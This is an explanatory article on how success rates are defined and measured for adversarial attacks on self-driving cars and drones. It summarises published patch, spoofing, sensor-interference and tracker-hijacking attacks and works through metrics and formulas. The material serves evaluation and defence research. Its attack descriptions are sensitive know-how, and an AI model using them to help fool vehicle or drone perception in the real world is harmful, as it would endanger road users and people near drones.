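# Measuring how often adversarial attacks on self-driving vehicles and drones succeed

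## What is attacked and what a success rate expresses

An adversarial attack on a self-driving vehicle or a drone manipulates what the machine senses and is intended to make its software compute something false about its surroundings or its own position. The manipulation may be a printed pattern on a road sign, a laser beam pointed at a sensor, or a counterfeit satellite signal. Researchers measure how often an attack works by its attack success rate, which is the number of successful trials divided by the total number of trials. The field is fairly young. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a structured survey, found 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI components of self-driving cars, the earliest from 2017.

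An attack success rate of 80% can mean that a neural network misses the sign in four out of five pictures, or that a car runs four out of five STOP signs. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the car uses camera images to decide when to brake.

### From a camera image to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a STOP sign while its camera takes 30 images, or frames, per second. An object detector, which is a neural network, processes each frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label (STOP sign, pedestrian, truck) and a confidence score. Detectors miss objects even when nobody interferes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed an ordinary STOP sign from the road for *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* An older detector, YOLO v2, found the sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 71.3% of frames at 10 to 15 metres, and in none beyond 20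 metres.

Because single frames are unreliable, a tracker links the boxes over time. It keeps a record for each object and uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object will appear next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two thresholds for these records. The tracker opens a record only after the detector has found the object in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after the object has been missing for much longer. The paper cites settings of 6 frames and 60 frames for video at 30 frames per second. The detector can therefore lose a STOP sign for almost two seconds while the rest of the system still uses the sign's record.

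The planner then takes the tracked objects, the car's position on a map and a prediction of what other road users will do, and chooses a path and a speed. For a STOP sign, it has to act before the car comes within its minimum braking distance, about 15 metres at 30 mph in the set-up of Wang and colleagues. A controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car slows, the next frame shows the sign from a new position, and the cycle repeats. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, so the system's actions change what it senses next. An error in one frame has to carry through all of these steps to alter the driving, and often it does not.

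Some designs replace the separate steps with one end-to-end model that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, describe an industry trend towards these designs and cite Tesla, which uses several cameras and omits LiDAR and radar. Shen and colleagues' 2022 statement that such models served only for demonstrations is therefore out of date. An end-to-end model may not output a list of detected signs, and researchers can then judge whether an attack worked only by how the vehicle drives.

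### What differs in a drone

A flying drone has to correct its balance constantly, so its software must keep estimating its tilt, speed and position, a task called state estimation. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) describes the usual sequence: sensors send readings to the flight controller, a Kalman filter merges them into one estimate, the flight controller compares the estimate with the planned path, and the motors make the correction. The most important sensor is the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes. A satellite receiver supplies the location.

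The filter does not accept every reading. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, satellite data must by default pass a set of quality checks for ten seconds before the filter uses them. The checks require, among other things, at least six satellites and an estimated horizontal error under 3 metres. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) explains that the filter then ignores any reading that fails a test of consistency with its own estimate. A false position far from that estimate may therefore have no effect. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), which studies another open-source autopilot, models a spoofed reading as the true measurement plus ordinary noise plus a term the attacker controls. The attack works if the filter accepts this sum and its estimate drifts from the true value.

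Many consumer drones can also follow a person, which adds a second loop around the first. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the tracking model stores a picture of the target at the start, looks for it in each new frame and returns a box. The drone then turns to keep the box in the centre of the image and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer, because a smaller box is taken as a sign that the person is walking away. Anything that makes the box shrink when the person has not moved away will therefore also pull the drone in.

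Landing relies on height above the ground, which PX4 can take from satellites, air pressure, a range finder or a vision system, depending on its settings. Some drones also steady themselves with a downward camera that tracks the apparent movement of the ground. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, reports a hijacking through such a camera.

### Products and research platforms

"Self-driving" covers machines with different designs. Most cars on sale with such functions offer driver assistance, at most Level 2 on the six-level scale of the engineering body SAE. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch and be ready to take over. Traffic sign recognition, a common assistance function, may only show the sign on a display, so an attack can defeat it without changing the car's motion.

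Robotaxis operate at Level 4, without a driver but only in limited areas and circumstances. They typically combine cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) names Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu Apollo as users of such sensor fusion. A pattern that hides an object from the camera leaves its shape visible to the LiDAR, but fusion does not guarantee protection. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 papers in which an attack made a whole vehicle fail, and finds the attacks spread fairly evenly between systems with fusion and systems that rely on one type of sensor.

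Consumer drones from companies such as DJI and HoverAir are closed products, so outsiders do not know which tracking models they use. Research platforms, by contrast, have public code that researchers can run in a simulator, where they can log every intermediate step and repeat a crash at no cost. This convenience helps explain why 18 of the 21 papers in the taxonomy concern cars, three concern drones, and most of the tests took place in simulation.

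A success rate from one of these groups may not hold for another. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks' reported success rates on academic models averaged 51.6%, but their overall success rate on the commercial models was 6.67%.

### Attacks by their effect

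A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real object. It usually uses an adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed in the scene to mislead a vision model, for example on the face of a STOP sign. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object that is not there, which can cause sudden braking.

In a misclassifying attack, the system finds the object but gives it the wrong label. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered speed-limit signs that a commercial car misread in real driving, and Shen and colleagues list attacks that make a system read a red traffic light as green. Other attacks leave the label correct but corrupt the object's position or size. For example, an attack on a drone that follows a target can falsely shrink the box around that target. Jia and colleagues' attack gives a tracked car a false sideways velocity, so that the tracker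 places it in or out of the victim's lane.

Other attackers feed false signals directly to a sensor. Laser pulses can add points to a LiDAR point cloud where there is no object. Counterfeit satellite signals can give a drone or a car a false location. Motion sensors respond to sound at their resonance frequency. The 2019 drone survey describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers used sound to drive a gyroscope's output to its maximum and forced the drone to land. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that falsifying one sensor is often not enough, because state estimation generally tolerates large errors in a single source. It cites an attack that overcame this by falsifying three sensors in a specific sequence.

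Of the attacks Shen and colleagues catalogued, 63.0% changed the physical scene and 27.8% interfered with a sensor. About a tenth required access to the vehicle's software or model training, a different problem from manipulating what the vehicle senses.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker designs the manipulation with full knowledge of the target model and can refine it against that model until it works. Two thirds of the attacks in the survey by Shen and colleagues were white-box attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the pattern on a model they have access to, called a surrogate, and then uses it against a system whose workings they don't know, hoping that both make the same mistakes.

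A high white-box success rate shows that the model has a weakness a fully informed attacker can exploit. A transfer rate also depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, so a low one may reflect a poor surrogate more than a robust car. Attacks sometimes transfer better to a commercial product than between academic models. Wang and colleagues found that one attack made a commercial function fail every time, although the attack's original paper had reported less than 20% transfer.

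Researchers disagree about how realistic the white-box assumption is. Wang and colleagues used transfer attacks in their 2024 tests because commercial sign recognition is closed and, in their judgment, nobody has a general way to reverse-engineer it. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker can buy the same drone and extract its model. I would not go beyond either claim without a demonstration on the product in question.

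### The fraction and its five parts

Written out, an attack success rate is N(success) / N(trials). Wang and colleagues give a plain instance in their 2023 simulations: the number of runs in which the car passed the stop line, divided by the number of all runs. For such a fraction to mean anything, five things have to be fixed:

- the attack, including what the attacker knows about the target
- the target system, with its hardware, software version and settings
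- the conditions, such as speed, distance, light and weather
- the success event, the outcome that adds one to the numerator
- the trial, the unit that adds one to the denominator

An attack, a target system and a set of conditions together make up a test cell, which researchers can run once or many times. The target system includes its settings, because they can determine whether an attack succeeds. For example, a drone running PX4 in its default mode resets to a false position if the operator switches on satellite positioning in mid-flight while the signal is false. In dead-reckoning mode, PX4 rejects a signal that differs widely from its own estimate.

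An invented example shows how much the success rate can change. Researchers attach patch A to a STOP sign and have one car that brakes for STOP signs by itself approach it 20 times at noon at 25 mph. They count a success when the car drives through without stopping. This happens 4 times, a rate of 20%. Each row of the table changes one part and keeps the other four the same.

| Part | Original | Changed to | Result |
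|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | patch A | patch B | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Target system | current software | the same car after an update | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Conditions | noon | dusk | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Success event | the car drives through without stopping | any part of the car passes the stop line | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Trial | one approach | a session of five approaches, with at least one drive-through | 3 of 4 (75%) |

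Testing a new patch, an update or a different hour requires new drives, but the 35% and 75% come from recounting the same twenty approaches that gave the original 20%. Researchers could also treat each camera frame as a trial. A frame lasts a thirtieth of a second, which is too short for a car to run a STOP sign, so success would instead mean that the detector missed the sign in that frame. This per-frame rate might well be 70% for the same twenty drives.

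Published papers do not always state all five parts. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues sorted the 21 papers they reviewed under twelve headings covering the attack, the system, the scenario and the outcome, but had no heading for what each study counted as one trial. Even without that heading, the reviewers had major disagreements over about 9% of the entries and minor ones over about 35%, partly because some papers did not give the information directly. They often had to infer from the description of the algorithm what the attacker was supposed to know.

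### Who uses the number

Researchers mostly want to know whether a new attack is stronger than an old one, or whether a defence weakens it. For these comparisons, the absolute success rate matters less than measuring it the same way each time. Shen and colleagues argue that results for whole driving systems are comparable only if the studies use the same scenario and calculate the metric in the same way.

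A manufacturer wants to know whether its product fails, at which step, and whether a fix helps. It has an advantage over outside researchers because it can run white-box tests on the real system and see whether the detector, tracker or planner passed the error on. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that the safety standards ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 stress this connection between model errors and failures of the surrounding system.

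Regulators need an estimate of risk on real roads and in airspace, and a success rate supplies only part of it. The rate measures how often an attack works once somebody has mounted it. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is, how much damage it causes, and how well the tested machine represents all the vehicles or drones in use. Regulators may also need to count different events as successful attacks. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes governments that restrict flights near airports and crowds but have few means of enforcing short-notice restrictions on a compromised drone. For these governments, a drone that enters a restricted area without malfunctioning is a failure, while a test that counts only crashes would record a safe flight.

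## Choosing what counts as a success and what it is divided by

A car travelling at 30 mph covers the last 45 metres before a STOP sign in a little over three seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 100 images in that time. Researchers can count those images as 100 trials, group them by distance and calculate a separate success rate for each stretch of road, or treat the whole approach as a single trial. Converting a percentage from one method to another requires knowing where along the approach the failures occurred.

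### The units of counting

The smallest unit for counting successes is the frame. The per-frame rate is the share of frames in which the model gives the output the attacker wants. It is popular partly because measuring it takes only a video and a copy of the model. In 2023, Wang and colleagues examined earlier studies of attacks that hide road objects and found that none went beyond this measure.

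Measuring success over runs of consecutive frames accounts for the tracker, which keeps an object's record through short gaps in detection. A hiding attack then succeeds only if the detector misses the sign in enough frames in a row for the tracker to delete the record. The number depends on the software. Wang and colleagues list 6 frames for the driving system Baidu Apollo, 5 for Autoware.AI and 40 for a tracker from the research literature. If a detector misses the sign in 60 of 100 frames, the per-frame rate is 60% however the misses are arranged, but the attack succeeds under all three settings if the misses form one block and fails under all three if no more than two come in a row. For an appearing attack, the tester counts consecutive detections instead, because these trackers create a record only after three or four of them.

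Other studies calculate a separate rate for each distance segment, because a more distant sign fills fewer pixels. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the one behind the 2019 tracking attack) divided the last 30 metres into five ranges and the viewing angle into five sectors, with more than 200 frames for each combination. On a cloudy day, the hiding attack's success rate fell to 50% in the farthest range straight ahead, which an overall average would not show. A single segment can also account for the whole average. For one attack on the detector Faster R-CNN, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 5.2% over nine ranges between 4 and 45 metres. The detector missed the sign in about 47% of frames at 40 to 45 metres and in none at shorter distances.

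An encounter is one approach to the attacked object, from when the vehicle could first detect it until the vehicle passes it. This unit suits failures on a road, where a car either stops at the line or does not. It is also the only unit available for some products. The production car that Jia and colleagues tested displayed a speed limit only after passing the sign, so each pass gave one result.

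An attack may count as successful on a route if the vehicle fails at least once along the way, or if its overall driving score gets worse. Under the first definition, the success rate depends heavily on the route's length, because a longer route contains more encounters. If each of ten signs independently has a 10% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Failures without any attack also add up, so a 1% chance per sign becomes 9.6% over ten signs.

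### Which frames enter the fraction

Even per-frame rates use different denominators. Jia and colleagues altered a 40 km/h speed-limit sign in several ways and defined their success rate as R = ΣNs / ΣNa. ΣNs is the number of frames that meet the success condition, and ΣNa is the number that count as trials. In the table, x is the clean sign and x′ is the altered sign or printed pattern. The score Z is the detector's probability that a box contains an object, multiplied by its highest probability for any label.

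| Attack | Success in a frame | Frames in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Z(x) > 0.25 and Z(x′) < 0.25 | every frame |
| Appearing | x′ gets the label the attacker chose | every frame |
| Misclassifying, any wrong label | x gets the correct label and x′ does not | frames in which x gets the correct label |
| Misclassifying, chosen label | x gets the correct label and x′ gets the label the attacker chose | frames in which x gets the correct label |

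The hiding rule counts a frame as a failed attack if the detector misses even the clean sign, so the success rate cannot exceed the clean sign's detection rate. The misclassifying rules exclude such frames from the calculation. Suppose the detector recognises the clean sign in 60 of 100 frames and the attack works in all 60. The success rate is then 60% for a hiding attack and 100% for a misclassifying one.

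Readers therefore need to be careful with the four rates that Jia and colleagues list side by side for drives at 20 to 30 km/h: 96.48% of 824 frames for hiding, 60.48% of 630 for appearing, 90.48% of 525 for any wrong label and 92.87% of 645 for a chosen label. The frame totals also make the experiment look larger than it was. A 30-metre approach at those speeds lasts 3.6 to 5.4 seconds, so if the camera recorded 30 frames per second, 824 frames amount to between five and eight approaches.

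Three of the four rules are also difficult to apply in practice, because they compare the clean and the altered sign in the same frame, and no camera can film both in the same place at the same moment. Testers have to record the clean sign separately and match the two recordings by distance and angle.

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, used a third kind of denominator, the number of frames in which their system detected a sign. They drove towards printed signs at about 10 mph from about 80 feet away, with a camera behind the windscreen. A shape detector searched one frame in five for circular signs, and a neural network labelled the signs it found. Altered traffic signs received the attacker's chosen label in 95.74% of the frames where they were detected, altered logos in 56.60% and specially designed signs in 95.24%.

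Those percentages come from few images. One approach at that speed gives about 33 sampled frames, and the smallest whole numbers that produce the three rates are 45 of 47, 30 of 53 and 20 of 21. The same paper's introduction defines the rate differently, as a share of all frames. If the shape detector found the sign in 70% of frames, 95.74% of detected frames would be only 67% of all frames. An attack that made the sign harder to find could raise the success rate among detected frames while lowering it among all frames.

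*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), the full account of the same research, gives slightly different road results of 92.82%, 52.50% and 96.51%, each averaged over two signs and three runs. For a transfer attack on a second neural network, it reports 96.68%, 32.73% and 97.71%. The paper notes that these transfer figures cover only the best-performing sign of each type, so it is not surprising that two of them are higher than the rates for the network the attack was designed against.

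The definition of a success rate should also include how the tested designs were chosen. Before their road test, Sitawarin and colleagues digitally created 440 altered traffic signs and varied their brightness, size and perspective. Only 36.65% of the resulting images were classified as the attacker intended. They then printed two designs that had done well. A real attacker would presumably pick the best designs too, so the success rate on the road is a fair measure of what an attacker could achieve, but it does not show how well a typical design made with the method would work.

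### The confidence threshold and the attacker's goal

The detection software ignores boxes whose confidence score is below a threshold. If a patch lowers a sign's score from 0.9 to 0.4, the software misses the sign at a threshold of 0.5 but still detects it at the 0.25 used by Jia and colleagues. Raising the threshold therefore makes attacks that hide objects look stronger and attacks that make false objects appear look weaker, even though the printed pattern is the same.

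The confidence threshold also affects whether the system reports false signs when there is no attack. In one example from Sitawarin and colleagues, the network labelled an ordinary logo as a "bicycles crossing" sign with a confidence of 0.59, and their system rejected it as a false detection. The altered logo scored 1.0 as a STOP sign. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would have accepted a false sign in both cases. If the denominator includes only frames with a detection, a high threshold can also exclude an attack's weakest frames and make the attack look more successful.

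The best threshold for a test is the one the product uses, although outside researchers usually cannot know it for a closed product.

What counts as a success also depends on the attacker's goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system outputs one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. For the same pattern and frames, the targeted success rate therefore can't exceed the untargeted rate. Sitawarin and colleagues considered only targeted attacks, which they regard as more realistic. Jia and colleagues tried both, with a separate pattern for each goal, and then tested the patterns on four detectors other than the one they were designed to attack.

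| Detector | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 99.78% | 58.62% |
| SSD | 100% | 46.38% |
| RetinaNet | 52.18% | 2.03% |
| CenterNet | 47.8% | 0% |

An untargeted definition of success counts harmless and dangerous errors alike. A car that reads a 40 km/h limit as 30 slows down, while one that reads it as 60 may speed up. The definition also has to specify whether the attack succeeds when the system finds no sign at all. Jia and colleagues describe the untargeted attack as requiring only that the system does not detect the altered sign as its original category, so both missed and misread signs would count.

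### Subtracting the failures that occur anyway

Wang and colleagues report a per-frame success rate of 71.2% for RP2, an adversarial patch on a STOP sign, against the detector YOLO v2. They print a dash instead of a rate for the clean sign, but we can calculate one from their measurements at different distances. They filmed the clean and patched signs from the direction of travel, with at least 400 frames per distance range, and the detector missed the signs in the following shares of frames.

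| Distance | Clean sign missed | Patched sign missed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | +41.8 |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | +10.0 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | −4.9 |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | −3.3 |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | −0.1 |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The average for the patched sign over all nine ranges is the published 71.2% (640.9 / 9). The same average for the clean sign is 66.4% (597.4 / 9). The detector never found the clean sign in five of the nine ranges, so the patch had no detections to prevent there, yet those ranges contribute 500 of the 640.9 points.

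At 10 to 20 metres, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. The patch itself probably did not improve detection. The two recordings will have differed in light and camera movement, which may be enough to explain gaps of three to five points.

The size of the remaining effect depends on which distances the average includes and how it weights them. The plain average gives the one-metre first range the same weight as each of the other ranges, which are five metres long, although a car at constant speed spends five times as long in each of them.

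| Frames averaged | Patched sign missed | Clean sign missed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–45 m, ranges weighted equally | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 |
| 4–45 m, weighted by length | 74.1% | 72.9% | 1.2 |
| 4–20 m, ranges weighted equally | 35.3% | 24.4% | 10.9 |
| 4–20 m, weighted by length | 33.6% | 30.4% | 3.2 |
| 5–20 m | 33.1% | 32.5% | 0.6 |

The last row matters most for driving because it covers the distances at which detection can still affect braking. Wang and colleagues report the 33.1% success rate, which equals the average of the rates for the three ranges from 5 to 20 metres. Over those distances, the detector missed the clean sign almost as often as the patched one. This fits their finding that the patch never made the simulated car pass the stop line.

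The hiding rule of Jia and colleagues would give another result, because it would count every frame beyond 20 metres as a failed attack. Wang and colleagues measured the two signs separately, so their figures only place the nine-range rate under this rule between 5.8% and 11.9%.

Subtracting the clean-sign miss rate can change which attack looks stronger. RP2 had a success rate of 71.2% but added only 4.8 points to the clean-sign rate. Another patch, designed against the newer detector YOLO v5, had a success rate of only 41.0% but added 15.0 points, because YOLO v5 missed the clean sign in 26.0% of frames on the same nine-range average. Wang and colleagues also redesigned RP2 to account for the car's braking. Its overall success rate rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%, but between 5 and 20 metres the difference from the clean sign grew from 0.6 to 52.1 points, and the simulated car then did run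 the STOP sign.

The uncorrected failure rate is useful because every missed sign affects a passenger in an attacked car, whatever the cause. The difference between that rate and the failure rate without an attack measures what the attack adds, and readers need both figures. Researchers can also restrict a comparison to conditions in which the system never fails without an attack. Wang and colleagues did this when they compared driving results, keeping only the speeds at which the car always stopped for the clean sign. Their result therefore applies only to those speeds.

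### Why a test needs a control pattern

Testing a clean sign measures how often the system fails when nothing covers the sign. It cannot show whether the attacker's design matters, because an ordinary sticker of the same size might cause as many failures. The 41.8% for RP2 at 4 to 5 metres could partly result from covering the sign with anything at all, since the comparison was only with a clean sign. Testing a control pattern, such as a random texture of the same size in the same position, separates the effect of the design from the effect of covering the sign.

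Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, included such a control, and it exposed a fault in their success metric. Their attack, DERAIL, targets end-to-end driving planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the highest-scoring one. They tested four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. They designed a pattern using full knowledge of each planner and digitally placed it on the nearest suitable vehicle in the camera images. They left out scenes without such a vehicle, so the results don't cover empty roads.

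NAVSIM rates each planned path by simulating it. The score is a product:

no at-fault collision × staying on the drivable area × weighted sum of progress, time to collision, comfort and driving direction

The first two factors are 0 or 1, so a collision reduces the whole score to zero. The weighted sum can change by small amounts, for example when the car makes slightly less progress. Bouzidi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the score was any lower than without the attack.

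On one recorded drive, a random texture had a 100% success rate against the planner GTRS-Aug, even though the driving score fell by only 0.01% and the collision rate stayed at 16.67%. Bouzidi and colleagues call this result spurious. The success rates for that drive are all either 0% or 100%, which suggests that they compared one average score per drive. If so, any fall in that average, however slight, would count as 100% success.

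The texture also scored 100% against a second planner, DiffusionDrive, but the collision rate rose from 16.67% to 25%. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes collision rates as unchanged for all planners. The percentages fit a drive with 12 scenes, where the increase would be one additional collision. A change this small may be chance, or the planner may react to any unfamiliar pattern on a nearby car.

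The results for the larger set of drives show the fault more clearly.

| Planner | "Success", random texture | "Success", designed pattern | Collisions, no pattern | Collisions, random texture | Collisions, designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 44.78% | 68.66% | 1.30% | 2.15% | 13.56% |
| GTRS-DP | 55.22% | 61.19% | 9.34% | 9.24% | 10.68% |
| GTRS-Aug | 47.76% | 50.75% | 2.59% | 2.60% | 9.12% |
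| GTRS-Dense | 41.79% | 52.24% | 0.69% | 0.73% | 2.90% |

The random texture succeeded about half the time, as one would expect if it raised or lowered scores at random and the metric counted every decrease as a success. Its success rate against GTRS-DP was 55.22%, even though the average score rose slightly. The metric also understated real harm. The designed pattern more than tripled GTRS-Aug's collision rate and the texture left it unchanged, but their success rates against that planner differed by only 3 percentage points. That gap is probably two drives out of 67, since all the success rates in the table are multiples of 1/67.

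The metric also loses information at the upper end. When Bouzidi and colleagues altered camera pixels directly instead of adding a pattern, an older attack and their own both achieved 100% success against DiffusionDrive, but the collision rate was 21.01% for the older attack and 38.42% for theirs. Readers can see this difference because the paper reports a collision rate next to every success rate.

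### Writing the definition before the test

A tester who has already seen the results can usually find a definition that flatters them. The following steps fix the definition in advance.

1. Name the harmful outcome, such as running a STOP sign, and choose the unit in which it happens. Use frames only if the question is about the detector.
2. State where a trial begins and ends, and on what grounds testers may discard one.
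3. Write the success condition so precisely that two people with the same recording would reach the same verdict. Include the confidence threshold, any required number of consecutive frames, the wrong answers that count, and what happens when the system detects nothing.
4. If success means a worse score, set a minimum fall that is larger than the variation between repeated runs without an attack.
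5. Plan equal numbers of trials with the attack, with nothing added and with a control pattern.
6. Decide how to weight distances and speeds, and record how many designs were tried before the final one.
7. Publish the number of successes and trials for each of the three groups, along with any percentage or difference.

A test of a patched STOP sign might define a trial as one daylight approach at 25 mph, from 45 metres away to the stop line, with the automated system driving. The attack succeeds if the front bumper crosses the line before the car has stopped. If the safety driver brakes first, the attack succeeds only if the car had already come within its minimum braking distance without slowing down. The testers make 20 approaches to the patched sign, 20 to a clean sign and 20 to a sign with a random texture of the same size, in shuffled order.

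## From camera frames to a whole encounter with a sign

If a detector misses a sign with an adversarial patch in 70% of frames, the chance that the car fails to react to the sign can be close to zero or close to 100%. The chance depends on where along the road the misses occur, whether they come in long runs, and what the software does with a sign it detects and then loses.

### Runs of hits and misses

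A tracker opens a record after a set number of detections in a row, usually written H, and deletes it after a set number of misses in a row, usually written R. A hiding attack can therefore work either by preventing the detector from ever finding the sign H times in a row or by causing R misses in a row after the tracker has opened a record.

Suppose the detector misses the sign in 70% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that it misses all of six given frames is 0.7^6, or about 12%. For forty given frames, the chance is 0.7^40, or less than one in a million. Six and forty are the R settings of Baidu Apollo and the research tracker mentioned above, respectively.

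An approach contains many more than six frames, though. In approaches of 100 frames, a run of six misses occurs in about 99% of them, while a run of forty occurs in about one in 80,000. So at the same per-frame rate, an existing record would almost always be deleted if the setting were six misses, and almost never if it were forty.

The threshold H also matters. Both trackers set it to 4, and at a 70% miss rate a run of four detections occurs in only about 43% of 100-frame approaches. In the other 57%, neither tracker would ever open a record, so the attack would hide the sign whatever the value of R. An attack that kept the miss rate at 70% all the way to the sign would therefore be serious. Published attacks often have a much lower miss rate at some distances. With RP2, the STOP-sign patch discussed above, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. At that rate,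 it would find the sign in all of four given consecutive frames about two thirds of the time.

In their 2019 paper on tracking, Jia and colleagues concluded that a hiding attack needs a per-frame success rate above 98%. They considered a tracker with R = 60 that already has a record of the object. One detection in 60 frames is enough to keep that record, so an attack that fools 59 of 60 frames (98.3%) still fails. A rate above 98% is necessary but does not guarantee success. If frames are independent, an attack that works in 98.3% of them has only a 36% chance of fooling every frame in a given run of 60. It would need to work in 99.8% of frames to have a 90% chance.

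Their own attack needs far fewer frames. It shifts the detected box slightly instead of only removing it, so the tracker predicts the wrong position for the object and cannot match it to its record when normal detection returns. In digital tests on 20 short driving clips, three consecutive frames were enough almost every time. Attacks that only removed the box succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless they lasted for R frames. Three frames out of 100 is a per-frame rate of 3%, so the average can be very low even when failure is nearly certain.

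### A sign remembered until the car passes it

A tracker drops an object within a few seconds of losing it. In a 2024 study of commercial cars, Wang and colleagues found that some production systems keep a detected sign in memory for much longer. They parked each car, held a real sign at the roadside in front of it for 1 or 3 seconds, took the sign away and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove the car past the place where the sign had been.

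The researchers used the dashboard to tell whether a car had remembered a sign. A remembered STOP sign would stay on the display until the car passed the sign's location. A remembered speed limit would appear at that point, because these cars display a new limit only after passing the sign. The researchers ran every combination three times. Three of the four car models remembered the sign in every run, even after a one-second display and a 60-second wait. The fourth model, which recognises only STOP signs, did not remember the sign in any run.

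We call this design spatial memory because the car deletes the sign when it reaches a certain place, however long that takes. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must prevent every detection that lasts long enough for the car to store the sign, from the first possible sighting until the car passes, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear needs only one such detection.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a road divided into two segments. An attack that works in every frame of one segment and no frames of the other has an average per-frame success rate of 50%. If the attack is meant to hide a sign, it always fails, because the car stores the sign in the segment where the attack does not work, but if it is meant to make a sign appear, it always succeeds. Earlier studies often called a hiding attack highly effective if it did well in most distance segments, but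 against a car with spatial memory it has to do well in all of them.

Spatial memory probably does not explain all of production cars' resistance to attacks. In transfer tests on the same four models, the car without spatial memory withstood every attack, and the only attacks that succeeded were against a car that has it.

### Two formulas for the encounter

Commercial cars are expensive and their software is closed, so Wang and colleagues looked for a way to estimate the effect of spatial memory from ordinary per-frame measurements. Their formulas use these quantities:

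- d, the distance from which the system can detect the sign without an attack
- n, the number of equal segments into which the testers divide d
- fᵢ, the per-frame success rate in segment i (for a hiding attack, the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign; for an appearing attack, the share in which it finds the false one)
- v, the speed of the car
- t, the shortest time for which the system must detect a sign in order to store it

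A car moving at speed v that needs time t to store a sign travels a distance of vt in that time. An approach of length d therefore contains m = d/(vt) stretches of this length. A hiding attack has to succeed in all m stretches. If the stretches are independent, the chance of this is the product of their success rates.

Testers rarely measure rates for stretches of exactly that length, because v and t vary and t is unknown. The formula therefore takes the rate for each stretch from the measured segment that contains it. With m stretches spread over n segments, each segment's rate appears m/n times in the product, and m/n equals d/(nvt). The estimated chance that a hiding attack succeeds over the whole encounter is then

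SysHA = f₁^(d/(nvt)) × f₂^(d/(nvt)) × … × fₙ^(d/(nvt))

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. The chance of failing in a stretch is 1 − fᵢ, so the same reasoning gives

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(d/(nvt)) × (1 − f₂)^(d/(nvt)) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(d/(nvt))

If a sign is in view for five seconds and a car needs one second to store it, m = 5. With a per-frame rate of 50% everywhere, SysHA is 0.5^5, or 3.1%, and SysAA is 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%. If the sign is in view for only two seconds, SysHA is 25% and SysAA is 75%.

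### Why the appearing attack is never behind

If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same rate in every segment, and the sign is in view for at least the time t, then SysAA is at least as high as SysHA. The proof uses the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers).

1. Let G be the geometric mean of the rates f₁ to fₙ, and let K be the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − f₁ to 1 − fₙ. Because nd/(nvt) = m, the formulas become SysHA = G^m and SysAA = 1 − K^m.
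2. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers. If the ordinary average of the rates is a, then G is at most a and K is at most 1 − a. Therefore G + K is at most 1.
3. G and K lie between 0 and 1. Raising such a number to a power of 1 or more cannot make it larger, so if m is at least 1, then G^m + K^m is at most G + K, and hence at most 1.
4. Subtracting K^m from both sides gives G^m ≤ 1 − K^m, which is SysHA ≤ SysAA.

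Wang and colleagues state the result without the condition on m, and their proof is different. They expand SysAA into a sum over all combinations of segments in which the attack succeeds or fails. That sum is correct only if the exponent d/(nvt) equals 1, because only then do a segment's success and failure terms add up to 1. The result can fail if m is below 1. For example, if every rate is 50% and m = 0.5, SysHA is 71% and SysAA is 29%. This exception hardly matters in practice, because a car with m below 1 would pass the sign before it had time to store it. In all the conditions they evaluated, m was at least 1.9.

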